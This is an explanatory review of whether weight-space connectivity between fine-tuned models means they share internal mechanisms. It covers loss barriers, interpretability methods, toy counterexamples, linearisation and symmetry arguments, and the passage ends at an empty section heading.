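# Does weight-space connectivity mean that fine-tuned models share internal mechanisms?

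## Background: fine-tuned models, loss barriers and what counts as the same mechanism

Two neural networks with the same architecture are linearly mode connected if every network made by blending their weights, in any proportion, performs about as well as the two originals. Networks fine-tuned from the same model are often connected in this way. If this meant that they also worked the same way internally, a researcher's findings about one would hold for the others. Whether it does is a question for interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

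### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 274,000 weights, and current language models have billions. A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. A training algorithm feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the outputs are wrong) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Batches arrive in random order, so two runs from the same starting point end at different points.

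Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and the developer saves the resulting weights as a checkpoint. Fine-tuning continues training from that checkpoint on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical questions or examples of polite conversation. The result is called a fine-tuned model, or fine-tune.

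Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers by freezing the weights and learning a correction to selected weight matrices. The correction is a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = AB, where A is n × r, B is r × m, and r is much smaller than n or m. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Adding AB to the frozen matrix gives an ordinary weight matrix again, so a LoRA fine-tune is a point in the same weight space as any other fine-tune. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over a million public models (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026, *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*), and many of them are LoRA fine-tunes of the same few checkpoints.

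### The straight line between two models

Let a and b be the weights of two models. The points on the straight line between them are

w(t) = (1 − t)·a + t·b, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5 each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. Writing L for the loss, the loss barrier is

barrier(a, b) = maximum over t of { L(w(t)) − [(1 − t)·L(a) + t·L(b)] }.

The square bracket holds the loss one would expect if it changed evenly from one end to the other, and the barrier is the largest excess over that expectation. Suppose model a has a loss of 0.20 and model b a loss of 0.40, and someone measures three points in between:

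| t | Loss on the line | Weighted average of the endpoints | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The barrier is 0.40, at the midpoint. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is near zero. A basin is a region of weight space in which straight lines join the models without a barrier.

This version of the formula, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) credits to Entezari and colleagues, is common, but some researchers instead subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) give that variant only for endpoints with roughly equal loss. This restriction makes sense because if the loss rose evenly from 0.20 to 0.40, subtracting the plain average would give a barrier of 0.10 even though the path has no hump.

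In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with six different training objectives. They report a sharp barrier on the line towards the model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But the losses they quote rise from 3.82 through 7.06 to 8.64, and 8.64 is the DPO model's own loss. On these figures, the loss does not rise above both endpoints. The meaning of a barrier also depends on how the loss is measured. Despite its high loss, the DPO model scored highest of the six on the benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its loss was high partly because the measure scored only the bare final answer placed straight after the question, whereas this model tends to write out long solutions first.

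Whether two models are connected also depends on the data used to compute the loss. L is an average over a set of examples, and the same line through weight space can be flat on one set and steep on another, so a claim of connectivity needs to name the dataset. Two fine-tunes, one trained on contracts and one on poetry, might be connected on general web text and disconnected on contracts. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the share of wrong answers on a benchmark as their loss. They moved the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model along the direction in which ten steps of harmful fine-tuning had pushed them. Safety collapsed quickly, while the scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up. Connectivity also depends on which models are compared. *π-Tuning* (2023) studied models that handle images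 and text, and tested them on a target task. The fine-tune for that task was linearly connected to fine-tunes for similar tasks, but a large barrier separated it from fine-tunes for dissimilar ones.

Connectivity is also different from closeness. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared variants within four families of language models and found their weights nearly parallel, block by block, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (a value of 1 means the same direction). It did not test the loss at points between the variants. Nikolich and colleagues compared only the changes that fine-tuning had made. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had changes with a cosine similarity of just 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, but the loss at the midpoint between them rose by only 0.004. The two results are compatible because the pretrained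 weights are much larger than the changes. They show that fine-tunes can move in very different directions without a barrier between them.

### Curved paths, straight paths and forked training runs

The first discoveries in this area concerned curved paths. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from separate random starting points. Error rose sharply along the straight line between two such networks. For the VGG-16 architecture, test error reached 90% at the midpoint, which is chance level on a task with ten classes. The researchers then gave the path one bend and trained the bend's position by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and adjusting the bend to lower the loss there. Accuracy was almost constant along the resulting path.

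Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same result in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a technique from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between the two endpoints and moved it sideways, towards lower loss, until it settled into a low-loss path. They concluded that the solutions found by training are better seen as points on one connected low-loss surface than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

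A curved low-loss path between two networks is weak evidence that they are internally similar, because the path has to be searched for and the search can get around almost any region of high loss. Garipov and colleagues valued their curves because the networks along them differed. Combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve worked as well as combining the predictions of two independently trained networks, which would not happen if the first pair made the same mistakes.

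A straight line can't be adjusted in this way, so fewer pairs pass the straight-line test. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) worked out when pairs pass. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random orderings and distortions of the same images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies, and counted the pair as connected if the highest error was less than 2% above the average error of the two endpoints.

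With k = 0, when the copies shared only their random initial weights, the error on the line rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. Copies of ResNet-20 were connected if they had shared the first 3% of training, and copies of the larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, were connected if they had shared the first 20%. A later fork also leaves the copies less time to diverge, which alone could have explained the effect. Frankle and colleagues checked this on two of the networks by giving each copy a full-length training run after the fork, and the results were indistinguishable. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the pattern with other networks, including the much deeper ResNet-110.

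Fine-tuning resembles forking a training run at a very late step, which is the main reason to expect fine-tunes of one checkpoint to be connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that models trained from the same pretrained weights stayed in one basin. The analogy is imperfect because Frankle's copies kept training on their original data, whereas fine-tunes move to new data, and often to different data from one another. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the evidence for connectivity comes mostly from models trained on a single task and may not carry over to fine-tunes on diverse tasks.

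*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes a second route to connectivity, which doesn't require shared training. Researchers reorder the neurons of one independently trained network to line up with those of the other, which leaves the reordered network's function unchanged. Fine-tunes of one checkpoint start with their neurons already in the same order.

### The vocabulary of interpretability

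The discussion so far treats a model as a point in weight space with a loss. Interpretability researchers look instead at activations, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each position in the text has a list of numbers called the residual stream. The network's components read from this list and add their results to it. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs transform it at each position.

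*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects its expression. In most studies this structure is a direction, and the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie along it. For example, researchers have found a direction for refusal that can push a chat model towards or away from declining a request. Barez and colleagues add that finding one direction for a concept does not rule out others.

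Two common tools rely on this idea. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may never use it. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs to change the model's behaviour.

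Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a given component. For example, a model should continue "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The experimenter saves one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that determines the answer. The saved activation can also come from another model with the same architecture, so the method is well suited to comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent.

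Enough experiments of this sort can identify a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that causally accounts for a behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling it to see whether the behaviour disappears, and by disabling everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, and a circuit is one way of describing a mechanism.

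### Four ways to be the same inside

People who say that two models "work the same way" may mean any of four things, which require very different evidence.

The least demanding standard is agreement on ordinary data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. By this standard, the resulting models were nearly interchangeable. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

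A stricter requirement is that the models respond alike to counterfactual inputs, which change one attribute to test whether a model relies on it. McCoy and colleagues used sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. The same 100 models had agreed on ordinary data but ranged from 0% to 66.2% correct on these pairs, which showed that they used very different strategies.

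Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) defined this requirement formally in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They assume that each input arises from a set of independent attributes, such as the shape of an object and the background behind it. An intervention resets one attribute at random. A model is invariant to the intervention if its loss does not rise, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A classifier that identifies objects by their shape and one that identifies them by their background may be equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but they are not mechanistically similar, because resetting the background raises the loss of only the second.

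The definition is weaker than its name suggests, because it tests only inputs and outputs. Two networks could both ignore the background and still recognise shapes by quite different computations. The test also covers only the attributes that the experimenter chose to vary.

To measure how similar two models' representations are, researchers feed both models the same inputs and compare their activations. They often use a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when inputs that are close together or far apart in one model's activations are also close together or far apart in the other's. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) applied CKA to BERT fine-tunes from McCoy's collection to see whether those with different strategies diverge in their early or late layers. This method can locate a difference between models,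 but it can't establish that what they have in common produces their answers.

The most demanding standard is that both models use the same causal circuit, meaning that the same components, connected in the same way, do the same job. Even a match by this standard can be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit did. These circuits shared most of their components across tasks, whether or not the tasks were related. Two fine-tuned models whose circuits overlap at this level may therefore share little more than general-purpose components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task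 but much less consistent within it.

The ranking from weak to strong is only rough. For example, fine-tuning might keep a circuit's components and connections and only strengthen them, so that two models share a circuit but give different outputs.

### From connected weights to transferable findings

The question matters in practice because researchers often analyse one version of a model while developers deploy another. Mapping a circuit or training a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into learned features) takes a lot of work, so nobody will repeat it for every one of the thousands of fine-tunes that a popular checkpoint may have. One analysis can serve all of them if its findings carry over, but otherwise a probe that flags deceptive answers in the original model could fail unnoticed in the fine-tuned product. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention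 that steers one model successfully may not work on another.

Connectivity looks like a cheap way to settle the matter, since measuring losses along a line is far easier than analysing circuits. Parts of the literature encourage the hope. Neyshabur and colleagues reported that models in a shared basin were also similar in their features, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models by averaging weights, ties successful interpolation to shared computational mechanisms as well as to low barriers. Lubana and colleagues argue that two models with no linear connection, even after reordering neurons, must be mechanistically dissimilar. The hopeful inference runs in the opposite direction, from a connection to a likeness, and it takes three steps:

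1. **Connected weights to shared features.** The loss stays low along the line, so the models represent the same properties of the input in the same directions.
2. **Shared features to shared circuits.** The models represent the same properties, so the same components combine them in the same way to produce the output.
3. **Shared circuits to transferable findings.** The same components do the work, so a probe, steering vector or circuit diagram made for one model is valid for the other.

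Each step can fail separately. A loss is an average over many examples, so different computations can produce the same loss. Two models can have the same features but weigh them differently. A steering vector tuned to the right strength in one model may be too weak or too strong in another, even if the circuit it acts on is intact. A finding can also transfer when some of the steps fail. For example, a probe needs only its own direction to stay the same, even if the circuits that read that direction have changed.

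## Mathematical arguments: what a straight low-loss path does and does not imply

Connected models do not always work the same way, and a model with two weights is enough to give a counterexample. The converse is also false, since two versions of a network with two neurons can work the same way without being connected.

### Connected models that use different inputs

Suppose a model with two inputs and two weights, f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, is trained to predict a number y, and both inputs equal y in the training data. For example, x1 might be an object's shape and x2 its background, if the two always go together. On this data the output is (w1 + w2)·y, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly.

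Suppose the pretrained checkpoint is (0, 0). Training only w1 gives (1, 0), a model that uses only the first input. Training only w2 gives (0, 1), which uses only the second. Every point on the line between them has weights (1 − t, t), which add up to 1, so the loss is zero along the whole line.

If x2 is instead random noise independent of y, and y and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, then the average squared error is (1 − w1)² + w2², which is 2t² on the line.

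| Weights | Loss when x2 = y | Loss when x2 is noise | Weighted average of the endpoints, noise case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two fine-tunes are mechanistically dissimilar by Lubana and colleagues' definition, because resetting x2 raises the loss of only one of them. Yet they are linearly connected on the training data. Measuring the barrier on the altered data would not reveal the difference either, since the midpoint's loss of 0.5 is below the weighted average of 1. The difference is visible in the two models' individual losses on that data, which are 0 and 2. A researcher who wants to know how two models respond to counterfactual inputs has to run both on those inputs, and in this case testing models along the line between them gives no further information about those responses.

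### Identical models with a barrier between them

The second example uses the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The first neuron's input and output weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1. Swapping the neurons changes only the order in which they are listed, so the network still computes the same function in the same way.

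Each weight in the swapped network is the negative of the weight in the same position in the original, so all four weights and the output are zero at the midpoint. Elsewhere on the line the output is (1 − 2t)²·x. If the target is x, with variance 1, the loss climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The midpoint performs no better than a model that ignores its input, although the endpoints differ only in how their units are numbered. Because of cases like this, Lubana and colleagues' conjecture that disconnected models are mechanistically dissimilar applies only after reordering the units.

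Barriers between very similar networks also occur in practice. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained networks that multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, with no ReLU or other nonlinear step in between, so each network can only compute what a single matrix could. The two networks in each pair started from the same random weights but saw images of handwritten digits in different orders. With eight matrices and the Adam training algorithm, the error on the straight line between their weights rose 68 to 74 percentage points above the average error of the two endpoints, although each endpoint classified more than 90% of test images correctly. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a simpler algorithm, the rise was at most 0.06 points at a moderate learning rate.

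### Small updates are connected whatever they taught the model

The two-weight model is connected for a reason unrelated to what it learned. Its output is linear in its weights, so blending the weights of two models a and b blends their outputs in the same proportion:

f(x; w(t)) = (1 − t)·f(x; a) + t·f(x; b).

The usual training losses are convex in the outputs, which means that a blend of two outputs never has a higher loss than the same blend of their losses. This is true of squared error and of cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. Averaging over a dataset gives

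L(w(t)) ≤ (1 − t)·L(a) + t·L(b).

The right-hand side is the weighted average from the definition of the loss barrier, so the barrier is zero. The proof holds wherever a and b came from, even if they are fine-tunes trained on opposite labels or two sets of random numbers. If outputs are linear in the weights, every pair of models is connected on every dataset, so connectivity carries no information about what the models have in common.

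The guarantee is weaker for the error rate, which isn't convex. If both endpoints classify an example correctly, so does every model on the line between them, because the right class keeps the highest score in any blend of the endpoints' scores. Examples that only one endpoint gets right may be misclassified in between. Two models that each fail on a different 10% of examples could therefore fail on up to 20% at the midpoint.

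Transformers are not linear in their weights, but over a short enough distance from the pretrained weights w0 almost any network is close to its first-order approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w0) + ∇f(x; w0)·(w − w0),

where the gradient ∇f lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. Researchers call the region where this approximation holds the linear regime. Models in it can fit the same training data in very many ways. If a linearised model has a million trainable weights and has to match 1,000 target numbers, there are at least 999,000 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing a single training output. The weight settings that fit the data form one flat, connected sheet, and models far apart on it may treat new inputs quite differently. The line w1 + w2 = 1 is a miniature version of that sheet.

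A similar argument works directly on the loss. Let d be the difference between the two models' weights and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. If the loss is exactly quadratic, then

L(w(t)) = (1 − t)·L(a) + t·L(b) − ½·t(1 − t)·d'Hd.

In a bowl, d'Hd is never negative, so the loss along the line never exceeds the weighted average of the endpoint losses. At the midpoint, it is below that average by one eighth of d'Hd. The two-weight model with noise in x2 matches this formula. Its H is twice the identity matrix and d = (−1, 1), so d'Hd is 4, and one eighth of that is the gap of 0.5 between the average and the midpoint. On the original training data, d'Hd is 0 and the loss is constant along the line.

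A barrier can appear where the loss curves downwards along the line between two fine-tuned models, but a short distance between the models limits its height. If the curvature along the line is nowhere more negative than −M, the barrier is at most M·|d|²/8, where |d| is the distance between the models' weights. Halving this distance cuts the limit to a quarter. Small updates therefore tend to leave models connected, regardless of what the models learned from them.

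Small updates also give a separate reason to expect shared features. In the linear regime, the gradients stay as they were in the pretrained model, and every fine-tune uses them as features to build its outputs. But the fine-tunes share these features because the updates are small, and finding a low-loss line between them provides no further evidence of this. Sharing features is also only the first of the three steps from connected weights to transferable findings. The two-weight fine-tunes, for example, have the same features available, x1 and x2, but rely on different ones.

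### How far real fine-tuning stays linear

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, then inserted the fine-tuned weights into the first-order formula and measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning it reproduced. A task passed if the formula reproduced at least half of the improvement, the gradients changed little, and a predictor built only from the pretrained gradients reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. This standard is lenient because a task can pass even if the formula misses half of the improvement.

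The failures depended on the prompt and the learning rate. RoBERTa learned in pretraining to fill in missing words, and the researchers turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. Fine-tuning was close to linear where the wording was natural, as in film reviews followed by a gap for "great" or "terrible". For sorting questions by type, the added prompt was only a colon, and the predictor built from pretrained gradients reached 56% accuracy, against 80% for fine-tuning. The pretrained gradients were sufficient for classifying news articles, but the best-performing fine-tuning run with Adam used a larger learning rate and left the linear regime.

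Malladi and colleagues' theorem similarly guarantees linear fine-tuning in the limit of infinite width, provided that the infinitely wide pretrained network would already solve the task given a suitable prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a related result for networks with attention, which holds with high probability if the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough. But fine-tuned transformers have finite width, and developers often fine-tune because the pretrained model can't yet do the task.

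For image models, the answer is more clearly no. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) reports experiments on CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, fine-tuned on eight tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs. When the resulting weights were put into the first-order formula, accuracy on the individual tasks dropped well below that of the actual fine-tuned networks. The experiments also combined all eight task vectors (the differences between fine-tuned and pretrained weights) into one model for every task. In the smallest CLIP model, this raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, but the first-order formula reached only 57.1%, or 38% of the gain. In the largest, it kept 52% of the gain. So convexity in the linear regime can't fully explain why these weights combine well.

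Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose weight disentanglement as another explanation. Two task vectors are disentangled if each one changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. This property comes from pretraining. When trained from random weights instead, the small model still learned the individual tasks to an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

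Disentanglement can also produce connectivity without shared mechanisms. Suppose one model is fine-tuned on traffic signs and another on satellite photographs, and their updates are fully disentangled. The satellite update then has no effect on the model's outputs for pictures of traffic signs. On those pictures, the line between the two fine-tuned models therefore has the same losses as the line between the pretrained checkpoint and the traffic-sign model. If those losses fall steadily as the traffic-sign update grows to full strength, there is no barrier on these pictures, whatever the satellite model has learned.

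Tests on language models since then have given mixed results. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors between 0.0008 and 0.018 for three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, on sentiment classification and a simple puzzle about coin flips. These tasks are easy and need little change to the model, which favours a linear approximation. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with four levels of grammatical rules and fine-tuned models on text that obeyed only half the rules at each level. A linearised model stopped using the dropped rules at the lowest level as early as the real network did, but it lagged behind at the higher levels. In this experiment, the approximation worked for local patterns but failed for the more abstract structure that interpretability researchers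 often care about.

A developer can push fine-tuning towards linearity by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between a model fine-tuned with this penalty and its linearised counterpart. The proof assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent, and outputs and gradients that change smoothly near the pretrained weights. The experiments with LoRA on RoBERTa-base used cross-entropy and AdamW instead. On sentiment classification, the gap was 1.71 and accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest penalty, compared with 3.40 and 92.4% under the weakest. With no penalty, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the weights moved furthest but the gap was only 2.79, so distance is an imperfect guide to nonlinearity.

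The studies so far compare outputs, but the question of shared mechanisms concerns activations. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured both in nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. Moving the LoRA weights a short way along the gradient changed the loss almost exactly as the first-order formula predicts. They then fine-tuned each model for 40 steps on single tasks and added pairs of the resulting task vectors. If activations were linear in the weights, the combined update would shift them by the sum of the two separate shifts. In four of the nine models the mismatch exceeded the 15% limit they had set in advance, and in both 7-billion-parameter models it was 32%. When they scaled the updates down to 30% of their strength, the mismatch stayed within the limit in all nine models.

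This is a narrow test, based on one layer's activations for 16 sentiment prompts. But 40 steps is a short fine-tuning run, and a longer one would usually move the weights further. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also tracked the directions in weight space where one task's gradients were concentrated. In the typical run, these directions rotated measurably within 16 to 80 steps, which counts against the assumption that the pretrained gradients stay fixed. In some runs the loss curved downwards along the gradient, so the quadratic bowl isn't guaranteed either.

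These results make connectivity hard to interpret. During brief fine-tuning on an easy task, the model stays roughly linear in its weights, so connectivity is almost automatic. Longer or more demanding fine-tuning leaves this linear regime, and a low-loss line between two such models is a real finding about the loss. It doesn't show that the models share a mechanism, because disentangled updates, for example, would produce the same line.

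### Reordering neurons before drawing the line

The swapped-neuron example suggests why networks trained from separate random starts usually have a high barrier between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of these barriers come from differences in neuron order, and that solutions found by stochastic gradient descent become linearly connected once their neurons are put in matching order.

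For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W2·η(W1·x), where η is the nonlinear step, reordering the hidden neurons means replacing W1 with P·W1 and W2 with W2·P', where P is a permutation matrix. The two changes cancel, so the function stays the same. Git Re-Basin, a family of algorithms by Ainsworth and colleagues, searches for a P that aligns one network with another. Its weight-matching version pairs up neurons to minimise the distance between the two networks' weights. Kiss and colleagues point out that the method removed the loss barrier only in networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. In their own experiments on ResNet-20 at normal and double width, barriers remained large after alignment.

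*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024) explains why wider networks are easier to connect by a straight low-loss path. It treats each hidden neuron as a point whose coordinates are its weights, so a layer is a cloud of points. Two networks trained in the same way from random starts give two clouds drawn from the same distribution. In a small layer the clouds look different, but as the number of neurons grows they fill the same region, and each neuron in one network has a close partner in the other. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, supplies the pairing and a bound on the remaining distances. Once the neurons are reordered to match their partners, the two sets of weights nearly coincide, so blending them changes very little.

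The required width depends on how many dimensions the cloud occupies. With N neurons in a cloud of dimension k, the typical distance between partners shrinks roughly as N^(−1/k). If k = 10, halving the distance requires about a thousand times as many neurons.

The result is fully proved only for very wide two-layer networks trained for the same length of time with very small steps. The proof also assumes that the initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution and that the activation function is smooth and bounded, which excludes ReLU, although the proof allows some relaxation. For deeper networks, it assumes that the neurons' weights are independent of one another. This holds at the start of training, but whether it holds for trained deep networks is an open question. Fine-tuned transformers meet few of these conditions. They are deep, training has made their neurons depend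 on one another, and two fine-tunes of one checkpoint are not independent draws because they share a starting point and may have seen different data.

The theorem still links mechanism to connectivity. The two networks it describes are alike inside, neuron by neuron, and this likeness produces the low-loss line between them. But a low-loss line would imply such likeness only if nothing else could produce one, and the two-weight model shows that something else does.

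Training methods can also separate solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks that fit their data perfectly, with weights inside the size limits that each training algorithm tends to impose. It proves that in a wide enough network, AdamW's solutions form a connected set, and so do Muon's. The paths may be curved, and the proof can require a very wide network. For Muon, it requires at least 4P neurons, where P is the number of different sets of training examples that can activate a neuron. With 1,000 examples and only three input dimensions, P can reach about a million. The paper also constructs a narrow network in which AdamW and Muon reach perfect solutions that are not connected by any zero-loss path, straight or curved.

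### Symmetries in attention and in LoRA

Transformers have symmetries besides neuron order. An attention head compares positions in a text by multiplying two weight matrices, one for queries (the information sought at a position) and one for keys (the information available at a position). Only their product affects the result. In a head with a single dimension, query weight 2 and key weight 3 give a product of 6, and so do 6 and 1. Averaging the two versions gives 4 and 2, whose product is 8, so the midpoint computes something different although the endpoints are equivalent. If the second version is −2 and −3 instead, both weights are zero at the midpoint, as in the ReLU example.

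In a full-sized head, any invertible matrix U can replace these numbers. Multiplying the query weights by the transpose of U and the key weights by the inverse of U leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. The same kind of change works for the matrices that read information from a position and write the result. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only symmetries of plain attention. The theorem requires that every weight matrix has full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product, conditions that almost all weight settings satisfy.

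Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. This rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so U cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in U from 16,384 to 128. Tran and colleagues also found that whether aligned transformers are connected depends heavily on the type of position encoding.

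The theorem doesn't establish how fine-tuned transformers are related, even though they normally satisfy its rank and distinctness conditions. It requires two attention layers to give identical outputs on all inputs, while fine-tunes at best agree approximately on some dataset. Symmetry is also unlikely to put barriers between fine-tunes, because they begin with the same head order and the same U. The loss doesn't change along a symmetry, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent with small steps has little tendency to drift that way. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can introduce some drift.

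When two models differ by a symmetry, whether an interpretability finding carries over from one to the other depends on the type of finding. Two heads related by U attend to the same positions for the same reasons, so a circuit diagram of one also describes the other. But a probe trained on the first head's queries would fail on the second's, because the same information lies along different directions in the second head's queries.

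LoRA has a similar symmetry. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko note that many pairs of thin matrices give the same correction, because AB = (AQ)(Q⁻¹B) for any invertible Q. So there are two different lines between a pair of LoRA fine-tunes. Blending the products AB gives the straight line in ordinary weight space, while blending A and B separately adds cross terms between the first model's A and the second model's B. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko switched from adding the thin matrices to adding the products, the median mismatch in activations fell from 0.18 to 0.13. Anyone who claims that LoRA models are connected therefore needs to specify which line they mean.

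### When features keep their neurons

Findings transfer neuron by neuron only if the same feature ends up in the same neuron in both models. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) call this neuron identifiability and ask when separate training runs achieve it in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. Other researchers had tried to force it by giving each neuron distinct fixed properties, for example by holding some of its weights constant during training. This removes the exact permutation symmetry, but it doesn't always make independently trained networks connected.

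The explanation is that the inputs to a layer usually occupy only a small part of the space available to them. A neuron that receives no input from a certain pixel can often reconstruct that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels, so it can replace a neuron that does receive it. The two neurons have different weights but are interchangeable on the inputs that actually occur. The two-weight model is an extreme case, since its training inputs all lie on the line x1 = x2, where the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same function. On inputs off that line, the two functions differ.

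Even when two neurons could both represent a feature, one may need much larger weights than the other. Bürgin and colleagues define the realisation cost of a function as the smallest weight size a given neuron needs to compute it. Training tends to favour small weights, so if swapping two neurons' roles would require much larger weights, separate runs should give those neurons the same roles. The analysis treats one layer at a time and assumes that the layer's inputs lie in a flat subspace, which is only approximately true in a real transformer.

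The setup splits a layer's weights into a fixed part F and a trainable part W, with effective weights F + D⊙W, where D scales each trainable weight separately. Fine-tuning has the same form, with the pretrained weights as F and every entry of D equal to 1. The realisation cost is then the distance that a neuron's weights must move from their pretrained values, counting only the directions that the data occupies. The weights need to move only a little for a neuron to keep its old role, but much further for it to take over the role of a very different neuron. This supports the expectation that lightly fine-tuned models keep their features in the same places. As in the linear regime, the support comes from the short distance to the shared checkpoint, which a researcher can measure without interpolating between the fine-tuned models.

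## Interpolation studies: when fine-tuned models are connected and how their features combine

Short fine-tuning runs leave models connected almost automatically, but longer and more varied runs might not. Most of the evidence comes from model merging, in which developers average the weights of several fine-tunes, hoping to get one model with all their abilities. Researchers can also compare the averaged model's activations with those of the original fine-tunes, which reveals more about mechanisms than measuring its loss does.

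### From one basin to model merging

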